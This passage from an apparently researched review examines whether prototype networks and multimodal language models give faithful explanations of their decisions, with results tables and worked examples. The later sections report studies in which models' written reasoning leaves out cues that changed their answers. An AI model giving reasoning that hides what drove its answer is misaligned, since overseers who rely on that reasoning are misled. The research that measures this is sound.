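Sacha and colleagues propose running each training photograph through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the box blacked out, and penalising any difference between the two heat maps. They also cover random rectangles of the training photographs with grey or noise. With both measures, the drop in ProtoPNet's score shrank from 23.7% to 1.7%, and the change in location from 24.0% to 8.5%. Accuracy stayed at about 76%, and the extra pass made training take about 40% longer. ProtoPool barely improved. ProtoTree's score became much steadier at a mild setting, with no loss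 of accuracy, but the strongest setting reduced its accuracy by ten percentage points.

### Hidden faults and false alarms

An imprecise heat map can hide a serious fault. In *This looks more like that*, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) added a yellow square resembling a sticky note to every stop sign in a training set of traffic-sign photographs. The ProtoPNet they trained recognised all the stop signs in the test set with the square, but only 6.5% of those without it. None of the heat maps for its ten stop-sign prototypes clearly highlighted the square, though those for prototypes 6 and 8 seemed to overlap it.

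Deleting those two prototypes lowered accuracy on signs with the square to 21.6% and raised accuracy on clean signs to 38.2%, which suggested that the network now relied less on the square. Gautam and colleagues then readjusted the final weights for the remaining prototypes, a normal step in training a ProtoPNet. Accuracy on signs with the square rose again to 88.8%, while accuracy on clean signs stayed at 38.2%. The other eight prototypes evidently also contained information about the square, which their heat maps had not shown.

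Gautam and colleagues therefore trace the similarity score back through the network, a method they call prototypical relevance propagation (PRP). It starts at the best-matching cell and works backwards layer by layer, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed. If a unit has 5 points of relevance and its three inputs contributed 6, 3 and 1 to its output, those inputs receive 3, 1.5 and 0.5 points. The points finally reach individual pixels in the photograph, including some far from the cell's own square.

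In a second network, trained with the square on only half the stop signs, the PRP maps highlighted the square for all ten prototypes, though much more for some than for others. The ordinary maps covered broad areas nearby. This network also recognised 94.6% of stop signs without the square, so the maps show that the square contributed to the score when present, but not that the network needed it.

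Xu-Darme and colleagues found the opposite error, in which the display makes a sound model look bad. They counted a highlighted patch as background if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird. By that measure, ProtoTree's standard display placed 35.4% of its prototypes and 51.9% of the matching patches in test photographs on background such as branches and sky. With PRP, both figures fell to 0.5%, which amounts to a single prototype. Anyone who trusted the standard display might have discarded a model that was using the birds. But in a ProtoPNet built on VGG19, PRP still placed 10% of the prototypes on the background.

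Xu-Darme and colleagues used a deletion test to compare how well the maps identify the pixels behind a match. They blanked out the pixels that each map ranked as most important, up to 2% of the photograph, and measured how much of the similarity score remained. For ProtoTree on test photographs of birds, an average of 95% remained with the standard map and 65% with PRP, so the pixels highlighted by the standard map contributed almost nothing to the match. The difference was smaller for ProtoPNet, at 71% against about 61% with ResNet-50, probably because the photographs were cropped to the bird and even a poor map would highlight part of it.

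Carmichael and colleagues ran a similar test in reverse. They started from random noise and restored the photograph's pixels in order of importance until the similarity score recovered. With a shortened ResNet-18, PRP needed 25.4% of the pixels and the standard map 96.8%. With a shortened ResNet-50, however, PRP needed all of them and the standard map 97.8%. PRP is therefore not reliably better, and a developer would have to test it on the network they are using.

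PRP is also a saliency method that runs after the prediction, much like those Rudin criticised. ProtoPNet makes its comparison as part of its prediction, but the map it produces to show that comparison is a post hoc explanation, and any better map of the same kind will be too.

### Restricting the receptive field

The alternative is to change the network so that each cell can depend only on a limited region. In PixPNet, Carmichael and colleagues take vectors from earlier layers, where receptive fields are smaller, and highlight the whole receptive field instead of an enlarged cell. They trained versions with different field sizes on uncropped bird photographs. The third column gives the width, in a 224-pixel image, of a square with the same area as the average field.

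| Feature extractor | Average receptive field | Width of an equal square | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, earlier layer | 9.7% | 70 pixels | 75.3% |
| VGG19, earlier layer | 22.8% | 107 pixels | 77.1% |
| VGG13, later layer | 33.5% | 130 pixels | 78.1% |
| VGG16, later layer | 52.5% | 162 pixels | 79.8% |
| VGG19, later layer | 70.4% | 188 pixels | 80.1% |
| ResNeXt | 100% | 224 pixels | 81.8% |

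Narrowing PixPNet's receptive field from 70% to 10% of the image lowers accuracy by about five percentage points. Even at 10%, a cell depends on an area nearly five times as large as the 32-by-32-pixel square in ProtoPNet's display. The most accurate version of PixPNet has an average receptive field of 100%, so it does not localise anything, although Carmichael and colleagues describe PixPNet as the only network of its kind that truly localises parts. Versions with mid-sized receptive fields guarantee that the evidence lies inside the highlighted region, but that region covers a third or half of the photograph.

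Comparisons with older designs may also be slightly unfair to PixPNet. Carmichael and colleagues inspected the published code of ProtoPNet and its successors and found that accuracy on the test photographs had influenced training, which tends to inflate results. For PixPNet, they used accuracy on a separate set of photographs instead.

Other designs cut up the image before making the comparison. *ProtoMask* (2025) uses an automatic segmentation of the photograph to create separate views, so that a prototype can respond only to what is in one view. *Keeping Parts Honest* applies the idea to a vision transformer, whose layers normally mix information from all over the image. It keeps the parts of the object isolated, and the contribution of part *k* to a class is

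contribution = *s* · *w*ₖ · (cosine similarity − 1)

where *s* is a learned scale and *w*ₖ is the share of the object that the part covers. If *s* is 10 and a head covering 30% of the bird has a similarity of 0.9 to one species and 0.5 to another, it contributes −0.3 to the first and −1.5 to the second, a lead of 1.2 points for the first. Pairs of parts add terms of their own. Each term depends only on the patches credited with it, and the terms add up exactly to the score for the class, so nobody has to estimate the location afterwards.

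A simpler improvement is to label the display accurately. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) shows each prototype's receptive field alongside the full training image and states that the larger image does not influence the decision. Most descriptions of this research are less careful. Le and colleagues, for example, write that part-based methods explain "where" and "what" in the input resembles the prototype, but the "where" is dependable only if someone has checked or restricted the receptive field.

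### Is it the right case?

Even if every box is accurate, the display may show a case that had little influence on the answer. Some language models classify a text by comparing its vector with prototypes, and display training texts to explain the result. In *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*, Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025) examined three of these designs, Proto-lm, ProtoTEx and ProtoPatient, and found their explanations unfaithful in two ways.

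Proto-lm and ProtoTEx display the prototypes closest to the input, but their predictions also depend on the final weights. Suppose one prototype has a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 0.2, and another has a similarity of 0.5 and a weight of 2. A display that ranks prototypes by closeness would put the first at the top, even though it adds only 0.18 to the class score and the second adds 1. ProtoPatient, which predicts diagnoses from clinical notes, has no such weights and so avoids this error.

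All three designs have the other fault. Their prototypes have no text of their own, so they display the training text whose vector is nearest. The model doesn't use that text to make its prediction. ProtoPNet's projection step solves this, but the language models omit it. Koulogeorge and colleagues found a distance above zero between every prototype and its displayed text in Proto-lm and ProtoTEx. This doesn't show that the difference matters, since a text very close to a prototype could still represent it well.

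Researchers who evaluated Proto-lm earlier reported that its explanations were faithful. They removed prototypes from the model and watched how its predictions changed. This was a sensible way to find out which prototypes matter, but it tested only the prototypes' vectors, not the texts that users would read.

The repair addresses both faults by ranking prototypes by similarity multiplied by weight, allowing only positive weights, and projecting each prototype onto the nearest training example after training. Average accuracy across tasks rose by 0.72 percentage points for Proto-lm and 0.64 for ProtoPatient, and fell by 2.94 for ProtoTEx. Some losses on individual tasks were large, although Koulogeorge and colleagues describe the losses as minor. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, a ProtoTEx built on the language model BART fell from 77.6% to 63.1%, and one built on BERT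 fell from 66.7% to 53.0%, close to the accuracy of guessing between two answers.

The repair also works poorly for ProtoTEx, which multiplies its weights by distances, not similarities, according to the paper's appendix. If all the weights are positive, the largest contributions can come from prototypes far from the text, and it would make no sense to display those as resemblances. For the other two designs, the repair ensures that the displayed cases took part in the calculation, but not that they are enough to explain the answer. Koulogeorge and colleagues acknowledge that the language model producing the vectors remains as opaque as before.

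### One royal beak, two species

The woodpecker's three displayed matches supplied only about half of its winning score. Soria and colleagues use an imaginary network to show how such an omission can make an explanation misleading. The network distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes and a grid of four patches. The prototypes have names to help the reader, but a real network would not supply any.

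| | Emperor beak | Emperor neck patch | Black back, white belly | Royal beak | Royal crest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to patch 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Similarity to patch 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Similarity to patch 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Similarity to patch 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| **Highest score** | **1** | **3** | **1** | **8** | **2** |
| Weight for "emperor" | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
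| Weight for "royal" | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| **Highest score, second photograph** | **6** | **7** | **1** | **8** | **2** |

The network multiplies the highest scores by the weights. For the first photograph, this gives

emperor = 1×10 + 3×10 + 1×7 = 47

royal = 1×5 + 8×10 + 2×15 = 115

The answer is "royal penguin", and a display of the strongest match would explain it by the royal beak. In the second photograph the royal beak is just as strong, but the two emperor features are much stronger than before:

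emperor = 6×10 + 7×10 + 1×7 = 137

royal = 1×5 + 8×10 + 2×15 = 115

Now the answer is "emperor penguin", but the strongest match is still the royal beak. The same explanation accompanies opposite answers, so it cannot account for either.

Koulogeorge and colleagues recommend ranking the matches by contribution. This would improve the display for the second photograph, because the neck patch contributes 70 points to "emperor". But it would not fix the explanation of the first, because the royal beak contributes 80 points to "royal" in both photographs and the classifier chooses "royal" for only one of them.

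### An explanation that guarantees the answer

An explanation has sufficiency if every input that matches it gets the same prediction. Soria and colleagues' version of this for prototype networks is the abductive latent explanation, a list of facts about the input's position in latent space that guarantees the predicted class. If φ is the condition that the list imposes and *c* is the predicted class, then

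for every input *x*: if *x* satisfies φ, the network predicts *c*

A list of every similarity score would meet this definition trivially. Soria and colleagues therefore look for lists that would lose the guarantee if any item were removed.

Their simplest method lists prototypes from highest score to lowest and stops when the listed scores guarantee the prediction. Any unlisted prototype must score between zero and the lowest listed score. At each step, the method tests the worst case against each rival class by giving an unlisted prototype the lowest listed score if its weight is larger for the rival, and zero if its weight is larger for the predicted class. If the predicted class still wins against every rival, the list is sufficient.

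For the first penguin, the list begins with the royal beak at 8, so the other four scores could be anywhere from 0 to 8. In the worst case, the emperor beak, neck patch and black back all score 8 and the royal crest scores 0. "Emperor" would then win by 216 to 120. Adding the next prototype, the neck patch at 3, limits the remaining three scores to between 0 and 3. The worst case is now 81 for "emperor" and 95 for "royal", so "royal" is guaranteed to win.

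The complete explanation is that the royal beak scores 8, the emperor's neck patch scores 3, and nothing else scores above 3. Half of this list describes a weak match with the losing species, which a display of evidence for the winning species would leave out.

Two other methods use the geometry of the latent space and record the distances between individual patches and prototypes. In the first, each recorded distance limits how far the patch can be from prototypes not on the list. If a patch is at distance 2 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 10 from another, the patch must be between 8 and 12 from the second prototype. The second method combines several distances. Knowing how far a patch is from two prototypes places it where two spheres intersect, and a smaller sphere around that intersection limits its distance to all the other prototypes. After reaching a guarantee,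 both methods delete any patch-prototype pairs the guarantee doesn't need.

The guarantee applies only to photographs with exactly the same values for the listed scores, and few others would have them. It mainly shows that nothing left off the list could have changed the answer. The list may also be longer than real photographs require, because the method allows for combinations of scores that perhaps no photograph could produce. Proving that a shorter list is enough would require knowing which vectors the feature extractor can produce.

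### Hundreds of comparisons

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average number of prototypes that the simplest method needed, and the average number of patch-prototype pairs for the method that uses distances between prototypes.

| Dataset | Prototypes needed | When the prediction was right | When it was wrong | Pairs needed |
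|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 8.8 | 8.8 | – | 6.2 |
| Stanford Cars | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 | 5,072 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 | 8.7 |
| Oxford Pets | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 | 3,755 |
| CUB (birds) | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 | 10,653 |
| Oxford Flowers | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 | 547 |
| CIFAR-100 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 | 323 |

The two counts are hard to compare on larger images because a prototype's highest score gives information about every cell of the grid, while a pair concerns only one. On the two CIFAR datasets, the grid had only one cell, so the counts are comparable, and the geometry made the explanation considerably shorter.

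ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each class and would typically show that many. The average number needed for a prediction stayed below ten only for handwritten digits. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations are misleading or optimistic for these models. That is probably right for birds, but the averages do not establish it for cars, where correct predictions needed 12.3 prototypes on average and many may have needed fewer than ten.

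On every dataset with wrong predictions, the explanations for those predictions were longer than the explanations for correct ones. For misclassified birds, the distance method needed all 98,000 pairs. Soria and colleagues therefore suggest that a very long explanation could serve as a warning that the prediction may be wrong. The gap between the two highest class scores might give much the same warning with far less computation.

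In *Beyond L2* (August 2026), Soria, Grastien and colleagues extended their method to networks that measure similarity in other ways, which required new limits for each design. For networks based on cosine similarity, they use the angles between vectors because angles, unlike cosine similarity, obey the rule about distances. For ProtoPool, which subtracts a prototype's average similarity across the image from its highest, they put limits on both quantities. For networks that represent each prototype as a bell-shaped probability distribution, they convert probabilities back into ordinary distances.

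PIP-Net's softmax and sparse final weights make the task easier. The softmax values at each patch sum to 1, so if the listed prototypes account for 0.9, no other prototype can have more than 0.1 there. A list of the prototypes with a positive weight for the predicted class gives that class's exact score, and the method then only has to check whether any other class could reach that score.

The next table shows the average number of prototypes in a guaranteed explanation, with the network's accuracy in brackets. Where there were two methods, the average is from the better one. The figure for TesNet on pets is an estimate from the reported share of 4.4%, assuming ten prototypes for each of the 37 breeds.

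| Design | Flowers | Pets | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 (82.8%) | 99 (89.3%) | 314 (83.9%) |
| PIP-Net | 103 (80.5%) | 30 (88.7%) | 18 (82.7%) |
| TesNet | 295 (81.9%) | about 16 (93.2%) | 58 (86.8%) |
| Bell-shaped prototypes | 257 (72.8%) | 63 (87.5%) | 95 (81.4%) |
| ProtoPool | – | – | 67 (82.5%) |

Shorter guarantees do not seem to require a less accurate network. TesNet was the most accurate design on pets and birds, and its explanations there were among the shortest. However, the number of prototypes needed varies widely between predictions. PIP-Net needed an average of 18 for birds, with a standard deviation of 38, so some predictions needed many more. PIP-Net also has the weakest claim to be case-based.

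Soria and colleagues prefer to compare designs by relative size, which is the length of an explanation as a share of the longest possible one. A PIP-Net explanation for pets is only 0.1% of the maximum, but it still contains 190 patch-prototype pairs, and a person would have to read all of them.

Computing time is another limit. For ProtoPNet on birds, the method based on spheres took about 41 minutes per photograph on average, compared with one second for the simplest method. For TesNet and the bell-shaped prototypes, the geometric methods did not finish on birds in the time allowed.

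### What a readable explanation gives up

Soria and colleagues accept that explanations of this length are arguably not interpretable by humans, but they attribute this to prototype networks rather than to their method. The finding weakens the comparison with Rudin's list of three rules. If a defendant satisfies the first rule, the prediction follows whatever else is in the file, so a judge can read a sufficient explanation in one line. A ProtoPNet's explanation of how it classified a bird is usually too long for a person to interpret if it is sufficient.

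PixPNet, a model by Carmichael and colleagues, drops the final weights and adds up the ten similarity scores of each species. By their count, this reduces the explanation of a class prediction from 4,000 numbers to 10. Those ten numbers give the exact score for one species, but to know that it scored highest, a viewer would also need the totals for the other 199 species, and so the other 1,990 scores.

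*Keeping Parts Honest* makes a different compromise by comparing the predicted class with only the next three classes. For each part, it reports how much more the part contributed to the predicted class than to those three on average. These differences add up exactly to the predicted class's lead over their average score. This may be enough for a birdwatcher choosing between a few similar species.

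A guarantee is a demanding standard, and few doctors could list everything that would have changed a diagnosis. A short explanation can still be useful if it makes clear which alternatives remain possible. Soria and colleagues' method already checks rival classes one at a time, so a display of three matches could also list the species those matches rule out and the ones they do not. For the first penguin, a display of the royal beak alone would have to list "emperor" as not ruled out.

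## When a language model says it compared examples, did it?

A guaranteed explanation of a prototype network's prediction is usually too long to read. Multimodal language models, which take pictures as well as text as input, can write explanations that anyone can read, but these may not describe how the models reached their answers. Given a few labelled photographs and a new one, such a model can write a paragraph that compares them and gives features as the reasons for its classification.

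A language model produces text a small piece at a time, computing each piece from the pictures, their labels, the question and the text it has already written. When it gives its answer, the written comparison is therefore part of its input. But it could also get the answer from the pictures directly, or from what it learned about birds in training, and the comparison would look the same. Finding out how much the comparison contributed takes an experiment, whereas in a weighted vote over a support set, each label's contribution can be calculated from its weight.

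### How DeepTaxon names a species

DeepTaxon, the species identifier built by Wang and colleagues, first ranks 400,000 labelled photographs of 10,000 species by their cosine similarity to the new photograph. It takes the first 16 different species in the ranking, with the four closest photographs of each, and passes these 64 reference cases and their species names to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small multimodal model, which writes the comparison and decides.

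The model learned to write comparisons by imitating ones that another language model had written for training photographs. Wang and colleagues kept the 76,621 comparisons that ended in the right answer, so one that misdescribed the bird but named the right species would have passed. The second and final stage of training did not check the descriptions either.

| Method | Accuracy on 10,000 species |
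|---|---|
| Choosing the most similar species from the search | 34.64% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the 64 reference cases, before training | 24.87% |
| After learning from the written comparisons | 57.80% |
| After both stages of training | 60.07% |
| Upper limit (correct species among the 16) | 79.81% |

The reference cases clearly affect DeepTaxon's answers. With one photograph per species instead of four, accuracy falls to 52.70%. Wang and colleagues also replaced the collection with labelled photographs of 102 kinds of flower. DeepTaxon then identified 99.17% of new flowers without further training, while a model ten times its size with no reference cases identified 48.43%.

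Wang and colleagues also claim that experts can trace "exactly which morphological features drove" each verdict. Their evidence is two worked examples. In one, the photograph shows a white-plumed honeyeater on a wire. The untrained model rejects all 16 candidates, partly on the grounds that birds with similar yellow heads are usually found in trees. DeepTaxon's text mentions the yellow head, greyish body and white collar, matches them to the third candidate and gives the right name. DeepTaxon's text is better, and an ornithologist could check it against the photographs. But a model that had recognised the honeyeater without using its own text could have written the same thing.

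Wang and colleagues measured how often DeepTaxon was right but did not test whether changing the comparison would change the answer. DeepTaxon's wrong answers also include comparisons. When the photograph showed a butterfly species missing from the collection, DeepTaxon correctly returned no match only 15.6% of the time. In most of the other cases, it presumably generated an argument for an incorrect species.

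### What asking for an explanation does to accuracy

If the written comparison produces the answer, a model that isn't allowed to write one should do worse. In a relevant experiment from *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) gave four multimodal models one or five labelled photographs of each of two, three or four classes, then a new photograph to classify. The photographs came from four datasets, covering flowers, pet breeds, textures and everyday objects (CIFAR-10).

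Each model answered under five conditions. In one, it gave only a label. In the other four, it had to write something before giving the label, which was either a short explanation, a list of visible features, a set of if-then rules, or definitions in description logic, a formal language for describing classes. The experiment had 2,080 runs in total.

| What the model had to write | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 VL 8B | LLaMA 4 Scout | Average |
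|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 96.9% | 94.4% | 95.1% | 88.5% | 93.8% |
| Short explanation | 97.2% | 94.1% | 92.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| List of features | 96.9% | 93.1% | 93.8% | 88.5% | 93.1% |
| If-then rules | 95.8% | 94.4% | 92.4% | 86.5% | 92.3% |
| Description logic | 96.2% | 92.4% | 83.0% | 88.9% | 90.1% |

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that explaining a decision is harder than making it. The averages fall at every step, but most of the drop comes from Qwen3 VL 8B, which lost 12.1 points under description logic. The other three models together fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. A short explanation in ordinary language barely lowered the scores, and LLaMA 4 Scout did slightly better with one. With standard errors of one to two points, these small differences could easily be due to chance.

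The top row is the most informative for judging written comparisons. The models were right 93.8% of the time without writing any reasons, so on tasks this easy they don't need a written comparison to find the answer. Qwen3 VL 8B is a more extreme case. Its description-logic explanations averaged 1.06 on a scale of 1 to 5 for covering what was in the photograph, yet its answers were right 83% of the time, so most of what decided those answers was evidently not in the text.

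The scores came from another language model, which rated each explanation on nine qualities, such as whether it was specific and whether the features it mentioned were visible. Ratings for naming features that distinguish the chosen class from the alternatives tracked accuracy best. Vague explanations more often accompany wrong answers, so vagueness may be a useful warning sign. But the rater was given only the new photograph, not the labelled ones, so it could not check a comparison between them. In a follow-up, a different rater scored how well explanations named distinguishing features, and ranked them in a broadly similar order with and without the labelled photographs. Even a rater given every photograph can only check whether a description is true, and a true description may have had no effect on the answer.

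### Do the labels on the examples matter?

Deleting one tumour from the hospital's file changed a verdict, and reversing all the labels would change it too. Researchers have tried similar changes on language models. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 labelled examples and a new item to classify, then replaced the labels with random ones. Across 26 datasets and 12 set-ups (six models, each with two ways of choosing an answer), scores generally fell by no more than five points. With every label wrong, one model's score on classification tasks fell by nearly ten points, but on multiple-choice questions it kept 97% of the benefit of having examples.

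The examples helped in other ways. Replacing their sentences with text from an unrelated source usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points with one of the two methods of choosing an answer. Min and colleagues infer that the examples mainly showed the models what kind of input and answer to expect. A model can benefit from labelled cases in this way without using any of them as a precedent.

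Larger models behaved differently. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label in the examples, so that positive film reviews were labelled "negative". A model that followed the examples would get nearly every test item wrong. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed them. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the accuracy of the GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing.

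Training mattered as well as size. Google's PaLM models scored as low as 31% when labels were reversed, but versions trained to follow instructions never scored below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) restored some of the lost ability by training models on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models still matched the reversed labels only 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another, about the same as random guessing.

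Reversed labels are a harsh test, because a model that ignores an obviously false label may be behaving sensibly. Still, the experiments show that including labelled cases in the input does not guarantee that their labels affect the answer. How much the labels matter depends on the model, its training and the task, whereas in a weighted vote the formula determines each label's effect.

### Pictures as precedents or as instructions

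The evidence for pictures is more recent and more mixed. In *Mimicking or Reasoning*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions about photographs. More worked examples helped when they came from the same dataset as the questions, but often made no difference or made results worse when they came from a different dataset for the same task. Some of the apparent learning was only about format, such as answering in one word instead of two, and some models copied an answer from an example.

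Huang, Zhu and colleagues then added written reasoning to each example, which should have given the models more to learn from, but the effect was small. On one dataset, VL-Rethinker-7B, a model trained to reason about images, answered 85.5% of questions correctly with one worked example and 85.7% with eight. Dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025) studied image captioning in *What do vision-language models see in the context?* and found that seven models attended mainly to the text of their examples and made little use of the pictures.

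*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports more favourable results for large models. The researchers edited pictures to contradict what models learn in training. For example, models often answer "two" when asked how many legs are visible on a three-legged peacock. The researchers then showed the models pictures of other animals labelled with the correct counts, such as a five-legged dog, and ran similar tests on colour, shape, direction and position. With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model gained 27.2 percentage points on the edited pictures and 2.9 points on normal ones.

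The examples clearly changed how the large models answered, and the pattern of gains suggests that the models began to rely more on the picture. But the five-legged dog helps by showing that the task is to count the visible legs, as an instruction would, rather than by resembling the peacock. A similarity search might well have returned a two-legged peacock and made the error worse. The instruction can also overcorrect. On counting, the 32-billion-parameter model gained 32.6 points on the edited animals but lost 7.0 on normal ones.

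Models with four and eight billion parameters gained much less, and Wang, Wu and colleagues report that shuffling the labels made little difference to small models. DeepTaxon's language model is about that size. Its accuracy suggests that training on comparisons probably taught it to use reference cases better than a model of the same size without that training. However, nobody has published a test of DeepTaxon with shuffled names.

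### Reasons that go unmentioned

Even if the examples do affect the answer, the written reasons may not show how. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged worked examples so that the correct answer was always the first option. This biased language models towards the first option on new questions, but the pattern did not appear in their step-by-step reasoning.

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, ran this test on newer models and extended it to pictures. They asked models which of two objects was closer to the camera and added a cue, such as a written hint or a thicker box around one object, that pointed to the right answer in one version of a question and the wrong answer in the other. When a model's answer followed the cue both times, they checked whether its reasoning gave the cue as a reason.

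Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason mentioned the cues much more often than other models, which hardly ever did. But even these models mentioned visual cues in their reasoning less often than written ones, and almost never mentioned a thicker box or whether an object was on the left or right. Including the pattern in worked examples did not make them more likely to mention it. On the answer-order test, which used only text, the newer reasoning models still seldom mentioned the order.

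Results on two sets of ordinary photographs suggest why. When models classified birds as waterbirds or land birds, every model's explanations sometimes cited the background as a reason. When they judged whether celebrities were blond, gender affected their answers because most blond people in the dataset are women, but none of their explanations cited gender. Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models mention a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. If so, a written comparison of tumours would cite the ragged outline but not the brightness of the scan, even though a radiologist most needs to know whether the model relied on brightness.

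In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model underlying DeepTaxon, on 50 pictures of coloured shapes that it had described correctly. When they added marks endorsing a wrong colour, the model chose that colour 44 times. In 40 of those cases, its reasoning did not mention the marks. In one of these, it described a purple polygon as red, as if reporting what it saw. In the other four cases, it mentioned the marks and still chose the wrong colour.

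They then added a written hint endorsing the same wrong colour. Errors rose to 49, but only six explanations now mentioned neither cue, so the model would have seemed more open. Most explanations mentioned only the written hint, and just eight of the 49 mentioned the marks.

Asking the model to describe its evidence and acknowledge any cues did not help much either. On 40 of the shapes, unexplained errors fell from six to none, but the model still made 39 errors. Across 12 combinations of model and task, errors rose in seven and fell in three after this request. However, models varied widely in how often they followed the marks. The newer Qwen3.5-9B did so on only eight of 48 shapes, so the Qwen2.5-VL-7B result should not be taken as typical of current models.

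### Can the text do real work?

The usual defence of written reasoning is that some tasks require it. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text, so on a long problem it may need to write down intermediate results, as a person does in long division. Comparing a bird with 16 candidates could well be such a task. Before training, the accuracy of DeepTaxon's language model fell from 28.63% to 21.62% as the shortlist grew from four species to 32. After training, it rose from 49.57% to 61.63% over the same range. The model may have learned to use its text to eliminate candidates one by one, but training could also have made it better at comparing the pictures without the text.

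Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, offer a more direct defence. They argue that an explanation which omits a cue may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since no short text could list everything that affected an answer. They also measured whether such text influences the answer. They asked language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, and examined reasoning that did not mention the hint. The hint's influence has two parts:

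direct effect = P(hinted answer | question with hint, original text) − P(hinted answer | question, original text)

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | question, text written after the hint) − P(hinted answer | question, original text)

In an invented example, a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% without the hint. If adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises this to 35%, the direct effect is 25 points. If supplying the reasoning written with the hint, but not the hint itself, raises it to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points, which must come from the text of the reasoning. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three smaller models on all three sets of questions, and it was sometimes larger than the direct effect.

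This refutes the idea that such reasoning is always made up after the answer is chosen, but the text can still omit the reasons for the answer. In another version of the experiment, black squares marked the correct answers in four worked examples. In the new question, they marked a randomly chosen option that the model had not originally picked. The indirect effect was generally larger than the direct one, so much of the squares' influence passed through the written reasoning, yet that reasoning almost never mentioned them. Zaman and Srivastava had proposed that if a model left out a cue only for brevity, the cue should appear when the model wrote many explanations. The professor hint often did appear, in close to 90% of cases for one model after 16 attempts. Extra attempts made little difference to how often the smaller models mentioned the black squares.

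The text a model writes can therefore help cause its answer and still leave out what shaped that answer. If a written comparison moves DeepTaxon towards the right honeyeater, the white collar it describes might be the reason, or the comparison might be passing on the influence of something else, such as the candidate's place in the shortlist. These experiments used general-knowledge questions without pictures, so they can't show which is more likely.

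One test is to train the same model on the same photographs to give only its answer, and see how much accuracy it loses. Another is to rewrite a comparison to favour a different candidate and see whether the model switches to that candidate. The rewritten text would have to leave out the candidate's name, because Rahimiakbar and colleagues found that suggesting an answer can change a model's choice more than supplying a full set of reasons.

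## Can people predict and check a model's decisions from its cases?

The last premise in the argument for ProtoPNet was that a person can use the displayed cases, for example to predict what the model will do or to catch a mistake. Asking people whether an explanation makes sense to them measures its plausibility, but testing whether they can use it requires a task with right and wrong answers. People can be asked to predict the model's output, which is scored against what the model actually does, or to judge whether the output is right, which is scored against the true label. Someone may do well at the first task and poorly at the second. For example, a nurse may know that a program calls every bright scan malignant and still be unable to tell which of those scans show cancer.

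### Predicting an output and predicting a change

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output from its explanation. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) measured it with two kinds of test, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as follows. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input with its output and explanation, then predicts the model's output for an altered version of that input.

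The six tumours on file illustrate the second test. The three cases nearest to the new tumour in size and outline were C, D and E, so the model classified it as malignant. Suppose the new tumour's outline score drops from 0.5 to 0.2. Someone with the whole file and the distance rule can work out that the nearest cases become C, B and A, all benign, so the classification changes. They would have to guess at that change if they had seen only pictures of C, D and E.

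Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation, including prototypes, for models that classified text or rows of data. They found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME, which fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour around one input, helped people predict outputs for rows of data. Prototypes helped in counterfactual tests, which asked people to predict the output for an altered input. How highly people rated an explanation did not predict how much it helped them.

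The prototype result is evidence that cases can help people predict a model's decisions. But people can read two sentences, or two rows with named columns, and see what they have in common. That is harder with the image patches ProtoPNet shows its users, such as two patches of feathers.

### Believing right and wrong predictions

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022), in *HIVE*, ran what they describe as the first human studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and assigned 50 to each of 19 studies. For comparison, they included two methods that produce heat maps. GradCAM is a post hoc method that highlights the regions that contributed to a prediction. BagNet is a network that collects evidence from small regions of the image and adds it up for each class.

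In the first task, participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. Each participant judged ten photographs, and the model was wrong about five of them. Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that participants could not rely on what they knew about birds. The table shows the results for birds, including two versions that added three example photographs of the predicted species.

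| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |
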